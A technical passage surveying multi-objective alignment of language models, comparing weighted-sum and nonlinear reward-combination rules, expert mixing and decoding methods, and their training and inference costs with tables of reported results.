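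Qiu and colleagues give a similar example, with two options that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). All mixtures of the two are Pareto-optimal, and equal weights give them all the same total, so a weighted sum can select any of them but can't specify which one. They therefore prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best scores and can select each point separately. The ties matter to a developer who wants a slider that moves smoothly from answering to refusing, but not to users whose preferences are a weighted sum, since they would be equally happy with any of the tied models.

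A KL penalty breaks the ties by giving each setting of the weights a single optimal model. The table gives the optimal model's average helpfulness and harmlessness in the three-response example, assuming the reference model gives all three responses equal probability. Results for weights below 0.5 mirror these.

| Weight on helpfulness | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.50 |
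| 0.6 | 0.54, 0.40 | 0.83, 0.15 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.61, 0.33 | 0.95, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.67, 0.27 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.73, 0.22 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.78, 0.18 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |

With a strong penalty, the scores change gradually as w changes but never get close to the extremes. With a weak penalty, the model covers the whole range, but nearly all the change happens near equal weights. The ratio of full answers to refusals is exp((2w − 1)/β), so w has to change by about 2.3β to go from ten refusals per full answer to ten full answers per refusal. At β = 0.02, this is less than half a step on the usual grid.

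A real front is smoother because it averages over many prompts. If answering a prompt instead of refusing gains a points of helpfulness and loses b points of harmlessness, answering becomes the better choice when w exceeds b/(a + b). This threshold varies from prompt to prompt, so raising w changes the responses to a few prompts at a time. The sudden change remains only if many prompts have nearly the same threshold.

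### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced points

Even without exact ties, equal steps in the weights can move the scores by very different amounts, a drawback of weighted sums that Das and Dennis described in 1997. In the table's middle column, moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 raises average helpfulness by 0.35, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 raises it by less than 0.01. The two steps between 0.4 and 0.6 cover about 68% of the front's length.

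The closed-form solution explains why. As w increases, the gap between the optimal model's average helpfulness and average harmlessness grows at a rate of

Var(r₁ − r₂) / β

where Var is the variance over the model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The scores move quickly at weights where the model is undecided between responses that favor opposite objectives. Once it nearly always gives the same kind of response, they barely move. In the example with β = 0.1, the rate is about 100 times higher at equal weights than at w = 0.9.

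Jiang, Huang and Chen use this kind of analysis to choose better weights. Their method, SURF, starts with evenly spaced weights, trains briefly at each one and measures the distances between neighboring points on the front. It then adjusts the weights to even out those distances, continues training, and repeats the process. The result depends on how the rewards are scaled, because doubling one reward's scale changes which points count as evenly spaced.

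The test of SURF used Reddit summaries, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and rewards for quality and faithfulness. The table compares SURF with a soup and with separate training at evenly spaced weights. The second column is the standard deviation of the distances between neighboring points divided by the mean distance, and the third is the longest distance divided by the shortest.

| Method | Hypervolume | Variation in spacing | Longest gap / shortest gap |
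|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.75 | 1.69 | 161 |
| Separate training, even weights | 3.76 | 0.65 | 5.9 |
| SURF | 4.03 | 0.30 | 2.9 |

SURF's results were roughly half as uneven as those of separate training. Its hypervolume was 0.27 higher, less than the standard deviation between batches of test prompts, which was at least 0.31 for both methods. Each batch contained only 64 prompts, and the ratio of the longest gap to the shortest varied greatly between batches.

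### What mixing inherits from the weighted sum

Parameter mixing uses the weighted sum only to train the experts. It then averages their parameters, so the resulting soup can reach points that separate training misses. In the one-parameter network above, the experts are at t = −1 and t = 1, and averaging them gives t = 0, the partial answer. This helps users who want each response to be balanced, but users who care about average scores would do better choosing an expert at random, which would give them 0.5 instead of 0.4.

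This kind of dent can't occur if mixtures always score at least as high as the corresponding average of the experts' scores, a condition called linear mode connectivity. Language model soups don't always meet it. In the three-objective test by Shi and colleagues, the soup had a lower weighted score than a random choice of expert at two of the ten settings. Parameter mixing can therefore create dents even when the attainable front has none.

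The spacing of a soup's points also depends on the path it takes between the experts. In the summarization test, the soup's points were spaced far less evenly than those of the separately trained models, and its hypervolume was only a fifth as large. The loss was much smaller in the comparisons with larger models, where mixing came close to separate training. The summarization test used a small model, which may partly explain the difference. It also didn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

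On a version of the submarine task, Jiang, Huang and Chen found the opposite pattern, with the soup's points almost perfectly spaced but short of the front. Separate training with evenly spaced weights left large gaps between points, the longest 17 times the shortest, and its hypervolume was 41% lower than the soup's. A small, evenly spaced grid of weights can therefore make mixing look better than separate training, even if each separate model is better at its own setting. Clustered points might also help explain why Xie and colleagues found only two or three non-dominated points among their separately trained models, since noise can easily make one of two similar models dominate the other.

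Prediction mixing shares more of the weighted sum's limitations. With perfect experts and exact mixing of whole responses, it produces the same optimal model as separate training at every setting, so its points are just as unevenly spaced. It also relies on the KL penalty to break ties. If the system always chose the response with the largest product, it would give only full answers or refusals in the three-response example, never the partial answer.

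Models conditioned on weights have the same target as separately trained ones, but they must also learn how sharply to respond to the weights. To match the table's last column, a conditioned model would have to go from an even split to nearly always answering when the stated weight changed from 0.5 to 0.6, then stay there as the weight increased further. Models conditioned on target scores avoid this problem because a request for 0.4 on both objectives specifies the partial answer directly, though they still need training examples with those scores.

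Correcting uneven spacing takes much less compute for mixed and conditioned models than for separately trained ones, because a developer can try hundreds of mixing proportions or stated weights without further training and keep those that give well-spaced results.

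## Combining rewards by rules other than a weighted sum

Some users want to combine rewards by a rule other than a weighted sum, such as scoring a model by its worst objective. Training a new model for every rule would take a lot of compute. Mixing existing single-objective experts can avoid this when the rule applies to average scores, although someone has to find the right mixing proportions. When the rule applies to each response, the experts don't contain enough information.

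### The main rules

Suppose four invented models have these average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: E (3.0, 0.6), F (2.2, 1.1), G (1.5, 1.4) and H (0.5, 1.7). Writing J₁ and J₂ for the two averages, the max-min rule picks the model with the highest value of

min(J₁, J₂)

The product rule requires positive scores and maximizes J₁^(w₁) · J₂^(w₂), which ranks models in the same order as the weighted sum of logarithms, w₁ log J₁ + w₂ log J₂. At equal weights, doubling a low score counts as much as doubling a high one.

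Tchebycheff scalarization starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best score on each objective. Here it is (3.0, 1.7), which no model reaches. The rule minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

max[ w₁(z₁ − J₁), w₂(z₂ − J₂) ]

The smooth version replaces the maximum with

μ · log( exp[w₁(z₁ − J₁)/μ] + exp[w₂(z₂ − J₂)/μ] )

When μ is small, this is close to the largest shortfall. When μ is large, it ranks models almost as a weighted sum does.

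| Rule, at equal weights | E | F | G | H | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (higher is better) | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 1.10 | E |
| Product (higher is better) | 1.34 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 0.92 | F |
| Max-min (higher is better) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.50 | G |
| Tchebycheff (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.25 | F |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 0.1 (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.25 | F |
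| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 1 (lower is better) | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.50 | E |

The Tchebycheff rule counts only the largest shortfall, so it can rank a model equal to one that dominates it. For example, a model scoring (2.9, 0.6) would tie with E. The smooth version breaks this tie because every shortfall adds to the sum. Qiu and colleagues proved that the smooth version is better at separating Pareto-optimal models from dominated models like this one.

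Some of these choices depend on the rewards' arbitrary zero points. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score changes the max-min choice from G to F and the product rule's choice from F to E. The weighted sum's choice is still E, and the Tchebycheff rule's choice is still F because the ideal point moves with the scores. Anyone who uses the max-min or product rule therefore has to decide what a score of zero means.

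Max-min differs from the search for worst-served preference weights in MAESTRO, where Lee and colleagues still judge each setting by a weighted sum.

### Averages, prompts and single responses

A rule can apply to a model's averages over all prompts, to its averages on each prompt, or to each response. Suppose there are two borderline prompts. Model X always answers the first, scoring (3, 0), and always refuses the second, scoring (0, 3). Model Y answers or refuses each prompt with equal probability, scoring (2.6, 0) or (0, 2.6). Model Z always writes a compromise that scores (1, 1). The table shows the result of taking the lower of the two scores at each level and then averaging.

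| Where the minimum applies | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over all prompts | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Averages on each prompt | 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Each response | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A different model is best at each level. The values fall from one row to the next because the minimum is a concave function, so the minimum of the averages is never lower than the average of the minimums. Reports of "worst-case" results therefore need to state the level, and a method that trains at one level may look poor at another.

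### Why rules for averages reduce to weighted sums

Suppose a rule f applies to a model's averages over all prompts. Suppose also that f never falls when a score rises, and that f is concave, so extra points never count for more at high scores than at low ones. Max-min, the product rule in its logarithmic form, and both Tchebycheff rules (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better) all qualify. With the usual KL penalty, the goal is to maximize

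f( J₁(π), J₂(π) ) − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

If π can be any probability distribution, the average scores are linear in its probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the overall objective is concave. No small step from the best model π* toward any other model can then improve that objective.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the rates at which f rises with each average score at π*. For a small step, f changes by v₁ΔJ₁ + v₂ΔJ₂, exactly as a weighted sum with weights v₁ and v₂ would. So no small step from π* can improve this goal either:

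v₁J₁(π) + v₂J₂(π) − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

This second goal is also concave, and a point that no small step improves is the maximum of a concave function. The best model under the nonlinear rule is therefore also the best model for some weighted sum. By the product formula for experts, it is proportional to

π₁^(v₁) · π₂^(v₂) · πref^(1 − v₁ − v₂)

For max-min, f has a corner where the scores are equal, but the argument still holds with suitable weights on the lowest-scoring objectives. These weights sum to one, so the reference model drops out of the formula. For the sum of logarithms, each v is w/J. If the best model scores 2.0 and 0.5 at equal weights, v₁ is 0.25 and v₂ is 1, so the reference model's exponent is −0.25. Using only the ratio of v₁ to v₂ would balance the objectives correctly but give the KL penalty the wrong strength.

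In the hunting example from the first section, with β = 0.5 and equal weights, the optimal model averages 1.53 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. Reducing the weight on helpfulness to 0.29 brings both averages to 0.75, which is the max-min optimum. A user who wants to maximize the lowest average reward thus needs an ordinary mixture with unequal weights.

v₁ and v₂ depend on the best model's scores, which nobody knows in advance. A developer has to find the weights by repeatedly mixing the experts, measuring the average scores and adjusting. This search needs no further training, but it does need reward models to measure the scores. The argument also relies on perfect experts and exact mixing of whole responses, so token-level mixing can still do worse than the best model.

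### Projection methods

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, turned this kind of search into an algorithm. They use a family of rules,

( w₁J₁^p + w₂J₂^p )^(1/p), with p at most 1

Setting p to 1 gives the weighted sum. The rule approaches the product as p approaches 0, and max-min as p goes to minus infinity. The user also picks a level c that the combined score should reach, and the score pairs that reach it form the target set.

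In each round, the algorithm mixes the experts with MOD and measures the average scores. It then finds the nearest point in the target set and uses the direction toward that point to set the next weights. If the scores are (1.0, 0.2) and the nearest acceptable point is (1.1, 0.6), the direction is (0.1, 0.4), which gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The algorithm averages the directions from all rounds to steady the search.

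Xiong and Singh tested this on LLaMA-2-7B. They ran seven rounds and estimated the scores from 100 training samples in each. The table shows the distance to the target set for p = 0.5, so lower is better. Each cell gives the result for harmlessness with helpfulness, then for harmlessness with humor. The last column shows results for a model trained by reinforcement learning with the nonlinear rule as its reward.

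| Weights in the rule | Projection | MOD | Rewarded Soups | Trained on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229, 0.335 | 0.808, 0.337 | 0.971, 0.362 | 0.555, 1.767 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051, 0.578 | 0.079, 0.572 | 0.666, 0.678 | 1.459, 2.011 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015, 0.720 | 0.103, 0.723 | 0.078, 0.882 | 1.314, 1.970 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067, 0.630 | 0.800, 0.722 | 0.707, 0.860 | 1.004, 2.411 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184, 0.217 | 1.137, 0.396 | 1.153, 0.391 | 1.526, 2.068 |

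The projection method came closest to the target set in nine of the ten cases. But MOD and Rewarded Soups used the rule's weights directly as mixing proportions, so their mixtures were designed for a weighted sum rather than for the target set. The projection method is MOD with different weights, so its lead shows that searching for the weights helps. For harmlessness and humor, though, the search made almost no difference at three of the five settings.

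The trained models' poor results may not mean that mixing beats training here. The rule needs non-negative rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced negative ones with zero, which they suggest may have left training with no signal for improving those rewards. The training objective also differed from the test, because training applied the rule to each response while the test measured distance from average scores.

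For the max-min rule, Xiong and Singh compared their projection method with a model trained by max-min RLHF, and each did better on one pair of objectives. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the projection method scored 0.034 and 0.497, while the trained model scored −0.135 and 0.393. On harmlessness and humor, the lower of the trained model's two scores was 1.146, against 1.097 for the projection method. Xiong and Singh nevertheless describe their own results as better overall.

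### Why experts can't serve a rule for each response

For a rule applied to each response, the optimal model has probabilities proportional to

πref(y | x) · exp( f[r₁(x, y), r₂(x, y)] / β )

To build this from experts, a developer would have to recover the rewards from their probabilities. But a perfect expert reveals only

β · log( π_i(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) = r_i(x, y) − β · log Z_i(x)

The last term is an unknown constant that depends on the prompt and the objective. These constants cancel in a weighted sum, as in the product formula for experts, but not inside a minimum.

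Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, that are equally likely under the reference model, and β is 1. The table shows three possible sets of rewards.

| Rewards for A | Rewards for B | Lower reward for A | Lower reward for B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 1 and 2 | 0 and 3 | 1 | 0 | A |

In every row, the first reward is 1 higher for A and the second is 1 higher for B. All three rows therefore produce the same two experts, one that picks A 73% of the time and one that picks B 73% of the time. No mixing formula can distinguish the rows from these experts, so none can identify the better response. This happens even with perfect experts and mixing over whole responses, so token-level mixing is not the cause.

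Reward models only partly solve the problem, because human comparisons also determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Xiong and Singh deal with this in their theory by assuming that every reward has the same known average under some baseline model. A developer could similarly subtract the reference model's average reward on the same prompt from each reward. Sampling from the reference model would then supply the missing constants, even if the developer had the experts but no reward models. But this changes the rule, which would then compare improvements over the reference model instead of the rewards themselves.

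Once the zero point is settled, a developer can train a separate model with min(r₁, r₂) as the reward. Mixing experts can't optimize this reward. The minimum depends on both scores of the finished response, so there is still no formula for optimizing it one token at a time.

### Finding the worst objective during generation

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), from *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, steers a frozen model toward its worst objective without using experts. The developer first trains value models for the objectives, as in MAVIS. At each step, the frozen model proposes several short blocks of text, typically 16 blocks of 16 tokens. RMOD then looks for the preference weights that minimize

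log E[ exp( λ · [w₁V₁ + w₂V₂] ) ]

where V₁ and V₂ are a block's predicted rewards, E averages over blocks from the frozen model, and λ plays the role of 1/β. This is the reduction to a weighted sum again, applied at every step. The step's goal is concave in the model and linear in the weights, so the developer can swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For fixed weights, the best model has the usual closed form, and substituting it leaves the expression above. At the solution, every objective with a positive weight has the same expected reward, and objectives with zero weight are already doing at least as well. RMOD adds the block with the highest weighted prediction to the response and starts again.

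The researchers used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and had GPT-4o judge responses to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A method won on a prompt if its worse score beat the frozen model's worse score.

| Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | at most 27.7 |
| Model trained to imitate RMOD | 57.9% | 8.5 |
| Same decoding with equal weights | 57.6% | at most 28.1 |
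| Reinforcement learning on equal weights | 54.6% | 336.1 |
| Direct preference optimization on equal weights | 52.8% | 0.5 |

RMOD's lead over equal weights is only 1.5 points, which could be chance with 1,024 test prompts. RMOD is hard to compare with the two trained baselines because one drifted very far from the frozen model and the other hardly moved. RMOD also optimizes expected scores at each step, while the test takes the minimum score for each response, so the test doesn't directly measure what RMOD optimizes. The imitation result is encouraging for training, since one ordinary model kept most of the benefit.

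Rewarded Soups and MOD, each tested at six weightings of experts trained with reinforcement learning, had lower worst-case rewards than even the equal-weight decoding. The methods also differ in how they steer the output, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule. That effect was clearer on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests scored on five objectives. Equal weights improved the other objectives but reduced safety, while RMOD raised safety, the worst of the five. On a third dataset with up to ten objectives, RMOD still did better than equal weights, but both methods got worse as the number of objectives grew.

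The researchers report that a small λ leaves the weights nearly equal and a large λ concentrates them on one objective, but the exact solution can do the opposite. In the hunting example, a strong penalty (β = 5) puts all the weight on harmlessness because the model can't move far enough to equalize the two scores. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.5 reduces that weight to 0.71. This difference probably arises because RMOD starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, whose size grows with λ, so at a small λ it may stop before it finds the worst case.

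### Conditioning on a rule

A conditioned model can take the rule for combining rewards as input. In *UC-MOA* (2025), Cheng, Cai and colleagues build a library of utility functions, each a small neural network that turns a response's rewards into one number. The networks can only produce increasing functions, and training pushes these functions to differ in value and slope.

The method ranks each training response against the rest of the data under every function. It then labels the response by adding a token to the prompt that names the function under which it ranks highest, and the language model learns to predict the response from the prompt and the token. In a later stage, the model generates new responses, and the method labels them in the same way and trains the model on the good ones. Users can state preference weights or rate a few example responses, and the system picks the function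 that fits best. Cheng and colleagues chose tokens over the numerical targets of Rewards-in-Context because language models often handle precise numbers poorly.

Because the functions apply to each response, this approach can learn directly from reward scores, which avoids the unknown-constant problem. But a label only identifies the function that suits a response best, so even a response that scores badly on everything gets one, and the first stage can train the model to imitate it. Choosing a function from stated weights can also be unreliable, because the system compares the functions' raw outputs and may too often choose a function that tends to give high numbers. The labeling step avoids this by comparing ranks.

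Cheng and colleagues report that their method achieved better Pareto fronts than earlier methods and that a user study favored it. But Pareto fronts of average scores are a weak test of this approach because they can't show whether individual responses satisfy a nonlinear rule.

### Training directly on nonlinear rules

The ordinary Tchebycheff rule is hard to train on because only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall affects each update, so the direction of training changes abruptly when a different objective has the largest shortfall. The smooth version gives every objective some influence. For model F in the earlier example, the helpfulness shortfall gets 73% of the influence at μ = 0.1 and 52% at μ = 1. Smooth Tchebycheff training is therefore weighted-sum training with weights that change as the scores change.

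In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) argue that no fixed μ works well in reinforcement learning, because the scores keep changing as the model learns. Their method lowers μ over time and raises it again when the objectives pull the parameters in opposite directions. They tested it on robots, including one that had to search an area while limiting its exposure, and report that it found trade-offs that a weighted sum missed and a fixed nonlinear rule couldn't reach stably. Jiang and colleagues also used the smooth rule in their city-planning tasks, but neither result comes from a language model.

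Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried several nonlinear rules on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk while saving energy, and found none that worked reliably. They trained every version with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm also common in RLHF. PPO estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, and limits how much one update can gain by changing an action's probability. They argue that a nonlinear rule changes the effective size of each update in ways this limit wasn't designed to control.

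They describe four failures:

- A log-sum-exp rule, similar to smooth Tchebycheff, was unstable when sharp and no better than a weighted sum when smooth.
- Adding a bonus for the distance to a known good solution gave every action in a situation the same bonus, so it didn't show which action to take.
- Weights based on the product rule grew as a score approached its minimum, which magnified errors. If the true margin is 0.1, an error of 0.05 either way can change the weight threefold.
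- Using a nonlinear rule only for objectives that hadn't reached PPO's limit made training change direction suddenly.

A weighted sum worked when PPO's limit on policy updates was applied to each objective before adding them up. On a simulated humanoid robot, this raised hypervolume to 376,000, from about 150,000 when the objectives were added up first. The improvement came from better training on a weighted sum, so a Pareto front that looks incomplete doesn't necessarily call for a nonlinear rule.

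The evidence against nonlinear rules is weaker than it looks from the list, because Ambadkar and colleagues give no figures for the failures. Their log-sum-exp rule also can't reliably identify the worst objective, because it operates on PPO's training signal for each objective, which is near zero at the start of an update whatever the average score. The rule's sign is unclear too, since they describe it as helping the objective that is doing worst, but it favors the one with the largest signal if training maximizes the formula as printed.

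Their diagnosis applies to weights that change within PPO updates. The search over mixing proportions avoids this problem because the experts are already fixed when the weights change. A developer who trains separate models could avoid it too by keeping the weights constant during each run and adjusting them between runs, but every adjustment would require more training.

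## What each approach costs to train and to run

Mixing models saves training runs, but combining their predictions adds computation to every response. Which approach uses the least computation overall therefore depends partly on how many responses the models will generate. Developers also need disk space to store the models and GPU memory to serve them.

### Training

Lee and colleagues timed six methods on harmlessness and helpfulness, using LLaMA-2-7B and an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

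| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 11 | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

A separately trained model and a single-objective expert each took about 9.3 hours to train, and MAESTRO's single run took slightly less. Training a model to follow many weightings therefore took no longer than training it for one. But a single model doesn't always take less compute than two experts. Panacea and Rewards-in-Context took slightly more than the soups because they need extra passes or stages.

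Searching for good settings can take more compute than the difference in compute between these methods. The figure for Bone Soups is a lower bound, probably because it leaves out the search for β. Trying three values of β on two backbones, each for 20% of the usual steps, would add about 11 GPU hours. Lee and colleagues also tried three learning rates for Panacea, and a developer who repeated that search in full would need about 61 hours.

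Karouzos and Aletras measure cost in training runs and generated responses instead of hours. For Qwen3.5-9B, they also report the number of adapter parameters each method stores.

| Method | Runs | Responses generated in training | Stored adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million |
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million |
| Parameter mixing | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million |
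| Hierarchical experts | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million |
| Five separately trained models | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million |

Five models cover only five settings. Covering eleven would take 352,000 responses, eleven times as many as LambdaMix needs.

Training on recorded comparisons takes much less compute than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't have to generate responses. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, needed about 1.6 hours on a 40 GB A100 to train each expert this way. At that rate, eleven models would take under 18 hours, less than Lee and colleagues needed for two experts. The datasets and settings differ, but mixing saves less training time when each run is this short.

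### Storage and memory

A 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter, so eleven full copies need 154 GB. Adapters of the size Karouzos and Aletras used take about 13 MB each, so eleven need less than 150 MB. With adapters, the main reason to avoid separate training is the training time.

A developer can also train models at a few weights and use them to cover the weights in between. One way is to use the nearest stored model, and another is to merge the adapters of the two nearest. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compares both with training a model at the exact weight requested. If the stored models have helpfulness weights of 0.25 and 0.5, a user who wants 0.4 gets either the 0.5 model or a blend of 60% of the 0.5 model and 40% of the 0.25 model. The blend may not match a model trained at 0.4, but models trained on similar rewards should be easier to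 average than experts from opposite extremes. Training five such models would take about 46 GPU hours at the speed Lee and colleagues measured.

GPU memory matters more than disk space, because the GPU has to hold the models and an attention cache for each conversation. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. LLaMA-2-7B needs about 0.5 MB of cache per token, or about 0.5 GB for a 1,000-token conversation. Newer models often have much smaller caches.

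In prediction mixing, every expert needs its own cache, even if the experts are adapters on the same base model, because different adapters produce different intermediate results. Ignoring other overhead, an 80 GB GPU with one copy of LLaMA-2-7B has room for about 126 conversations of 1,000 tokens. That drops to about 50 with two complete experts, or about 63 with two adapters on one shared base.

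Shi and colleagues acknowledge that MOD needs more memory, and suggest using adapters or spreading the models across machines. Adapters keep the memory for model parameters low. Chen and colleagues measured about 15 GB for each of MOD, GenARM and PARM, roughly what a single 7-billion-parameter model needs. But because the figure is the same for all three methods, it doesn't show how the caches add up when many users share a GPU.

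### Computation for each token

A dense model with P parameters needs about 2P operations to generate a token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. (This leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.) Prediction mixing with M full models needs

2PM operations per token

Mixing two 7-billion-parameter experts takes 28 billion operations per token, instead of 14 billion for one model. Sharing a base model between the experts saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations, because the system still runs the base once with each adapter.

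Steering a frozen model of P parameters with M smaller guides of G parameters each takes 2(P + MG) operations. PARM combines the objectives in one guide, so it takes 2(P + G) operations however many objectives there are.

Parameter mixing adds no overhead at inference once the developer has merged the experts. Merging becomes awkward when many users want different balances, because each balance needs its own 14 GB copy. With adapters, the server can keep the base model separate and add the adapters' outputs in the proportions each request specifies, so users with different weights can share the same base and adapters. For LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B, the adapters add about 0.15% to the operations per token, although small extra steps can slow a server by more than their operation count suggests.

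A model that reads the objective weights from its prompt has to process a longer prompt. MAESTRO's instructions and objective descriptions add roughly 80 tokens, which increases the computation by over 40% in an exchange of 180 tokens. The added delay is short because the model processes prompt tokens in parallel. The server could cache these instructions and reuse them, but it would need a separate cache for each setting of the weights, because the weights come first in the prompt and affect everything after them.

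Mixing the predictions of two adapters on a shared base doubles the operations but could add little delay on a quiet server. To generate one token for one user, a GPU must read all 14 GB of parameters from memory, which takes about 7 milliseconds on an 80 GB A100. The arithmetic takes less than 0.1 milliseconds at full speed. Texts processed together share the reading time, as do two adapters on the same base. On a busy server that already processes hundreds of texts together, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the time approaches double.

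*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* reports that a 2-billion-parameter model took 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens to write one response, and 1.0 seconds to write 16 responses and choose the best. With sharing, the second procedure took only about three times as long, even though it needs at least 16 times as many operations.

### Measured speeds

The table compares the number of parameters each method runs per token with the measured time. Xu and colleagues used one objective, while Lin and colleagues and *UniARM* used three. The studies used different hardware and software, so times are comparable only within a study.

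| Study and GPU | Method | Parameters run per token | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, A6000 | GenARM | 14 billion | 5.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, A40 | MOD with small guides | 11.4 billion | 11.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, A40 | GenARM | 10.3 billion | 9.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, A40 | PARM | 8.1 billion | 7.6 |
| *UniARM*, A800 | GenARM | 34 billion | 14.5 |
| *UniARM*, A800 | PARM | 20 billion | 6.8 |

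The formula predicts the results of Lin and colleagues well. GenARM should take 1.27 times as long as PARM, and the measured ratio was 1.24. The small-guide version of MOD should take 1.41 times as long as PARM, assuming it also runs the untuned small model that MOD's formula requires, and the measured ratio was 1.51. In the *UniARM* test, GenARM should take 1.7 times as long as PARM, but the measured ratio was 2.1. That is closer to the ratio of model runs, which is four to two, and suggests that each run has a substantial fixed overhead.

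Chen and colleagues measured 14.3 seconds per prompt for PARM, which runs two models per token, and 22.3 seconds for GenARM, which runs three. They give no time for the ordinary version of MOD, but it needs two runs of a model, so it would probably take about as long as PARM. Their own method, CAGE, treats the objectives as players in a game and computes an equilibrium at every token. It took 67 seconds per prompt, including about 45 to solve the game.

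At these speeds, testing can take longer than training. PARM took four hours to answer 1,000 prompts at one setting of the weights, so testing eleven settings would take 44 hours, compared with 1.6 hours for training.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Small guides help most when the model they steer is large, because they add proportionally less computation. Two 7-billion-parameter guides triple the parameter count of a system built on another 7-billion-parameter model, but they add only 20% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues used a single 7-billion-parameter guide to steer the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2 toward one overall preference. The guide achieved more than 70% of the improvement from tuning the large model itself, with 10% more computation per token.

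Speculative decoding can speed up generation without changing the output distribution. Usually, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all in a single run. For a mixture, one expert could write the draft and the other could process it all at once. The system would then accept or replace each token so that the output follows the mixed probabilities.

If expert 1 drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of passing, the system gets an average of 2.95 tokens from five model runs, or 1.7 runs per token instead of 2. Total computation goes up, because both experts process draft tokens that the system later discards. The speedup depends on how much expert 1's probabilities overlap with the mixture's. Speculation should therefore work best when expert 1 has most of the weight, and worst when the experts disagree and have similar weights. If the experts already run at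 the same time on separate GPUs, this version may not help.

A developer can also train an ordinary model on responses that guided decoding produced. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, while the model trained to imitate it took 0.32 seconds and had nearly the same win rate. But that model learned only one rule for combining the objectives. To keep the balance adjustable, a developer would have to train a separate imitating model for each setting, or put the weights in the prompt and train a conditioned model on the mixture's responses.

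### When prediction mixing stops being cheaper

Prediction mixing costs less than separate training until its extra computation uses up what it saved in training:

break-even tokens = training computation saved / extra computation per token

Suppose every training run generates 32,000 responses, as in the LambdaMix study. For each token, generation takes about 2P operations, the reference model's pass to calculate the KL penalty takes 2P, and one parameter update takes 6P, for a total of about 10P. An update that trains only an adapter takes closer to 4P, which would lower the break-even points given below by 20%. Reward models and repeated updates on the same responses would add to the training compute.

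Mixing two full experts adds 2P operations to every token served, so one training response takes as much computation as mixing adds to five served responses of the same length. Each avoided training run therefore saves as much computation as mixing adds to 160,000 served responses, whatever the size of the model.

| Objectives and weight settings | Runs avoided | Extra operations per token | Break-even point |
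|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives, 5 settings | 3 | 2P | 480,000 responses |
| Two objectives, 11 settings | 9 | 2P | 1.4 million responses |
| Three objectives, 66 settings | 63 | 4P | 5.0 million responses |

The GPU hours from Lee and colleagues give a second estimate. Training two experts instead of eleven models saves 83.4 hours. If a GPU can generate 2,000 tokens per second with one model and half as many with two, the slower generation uses up that saving after 600 million tokens, or 4.7 million responses of 128 tokens. If the single-model speed is 20 tokens per second, which is closer to the speeds in these studies, the saving is used up after 47,000 responses.

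A service that writes a million responses a day would pass most of these break-even points within a week. Mixing is better suited to a service that has few users or often replaces its base model, since each replacement requires repeating the training. Small guides also raise the break-even point. Under the same assumptions, using two 7-billion-parameter guides would be cheaper than tuning a 70-billion-parameter model eleven times until the service had written about 8.6 million responses.

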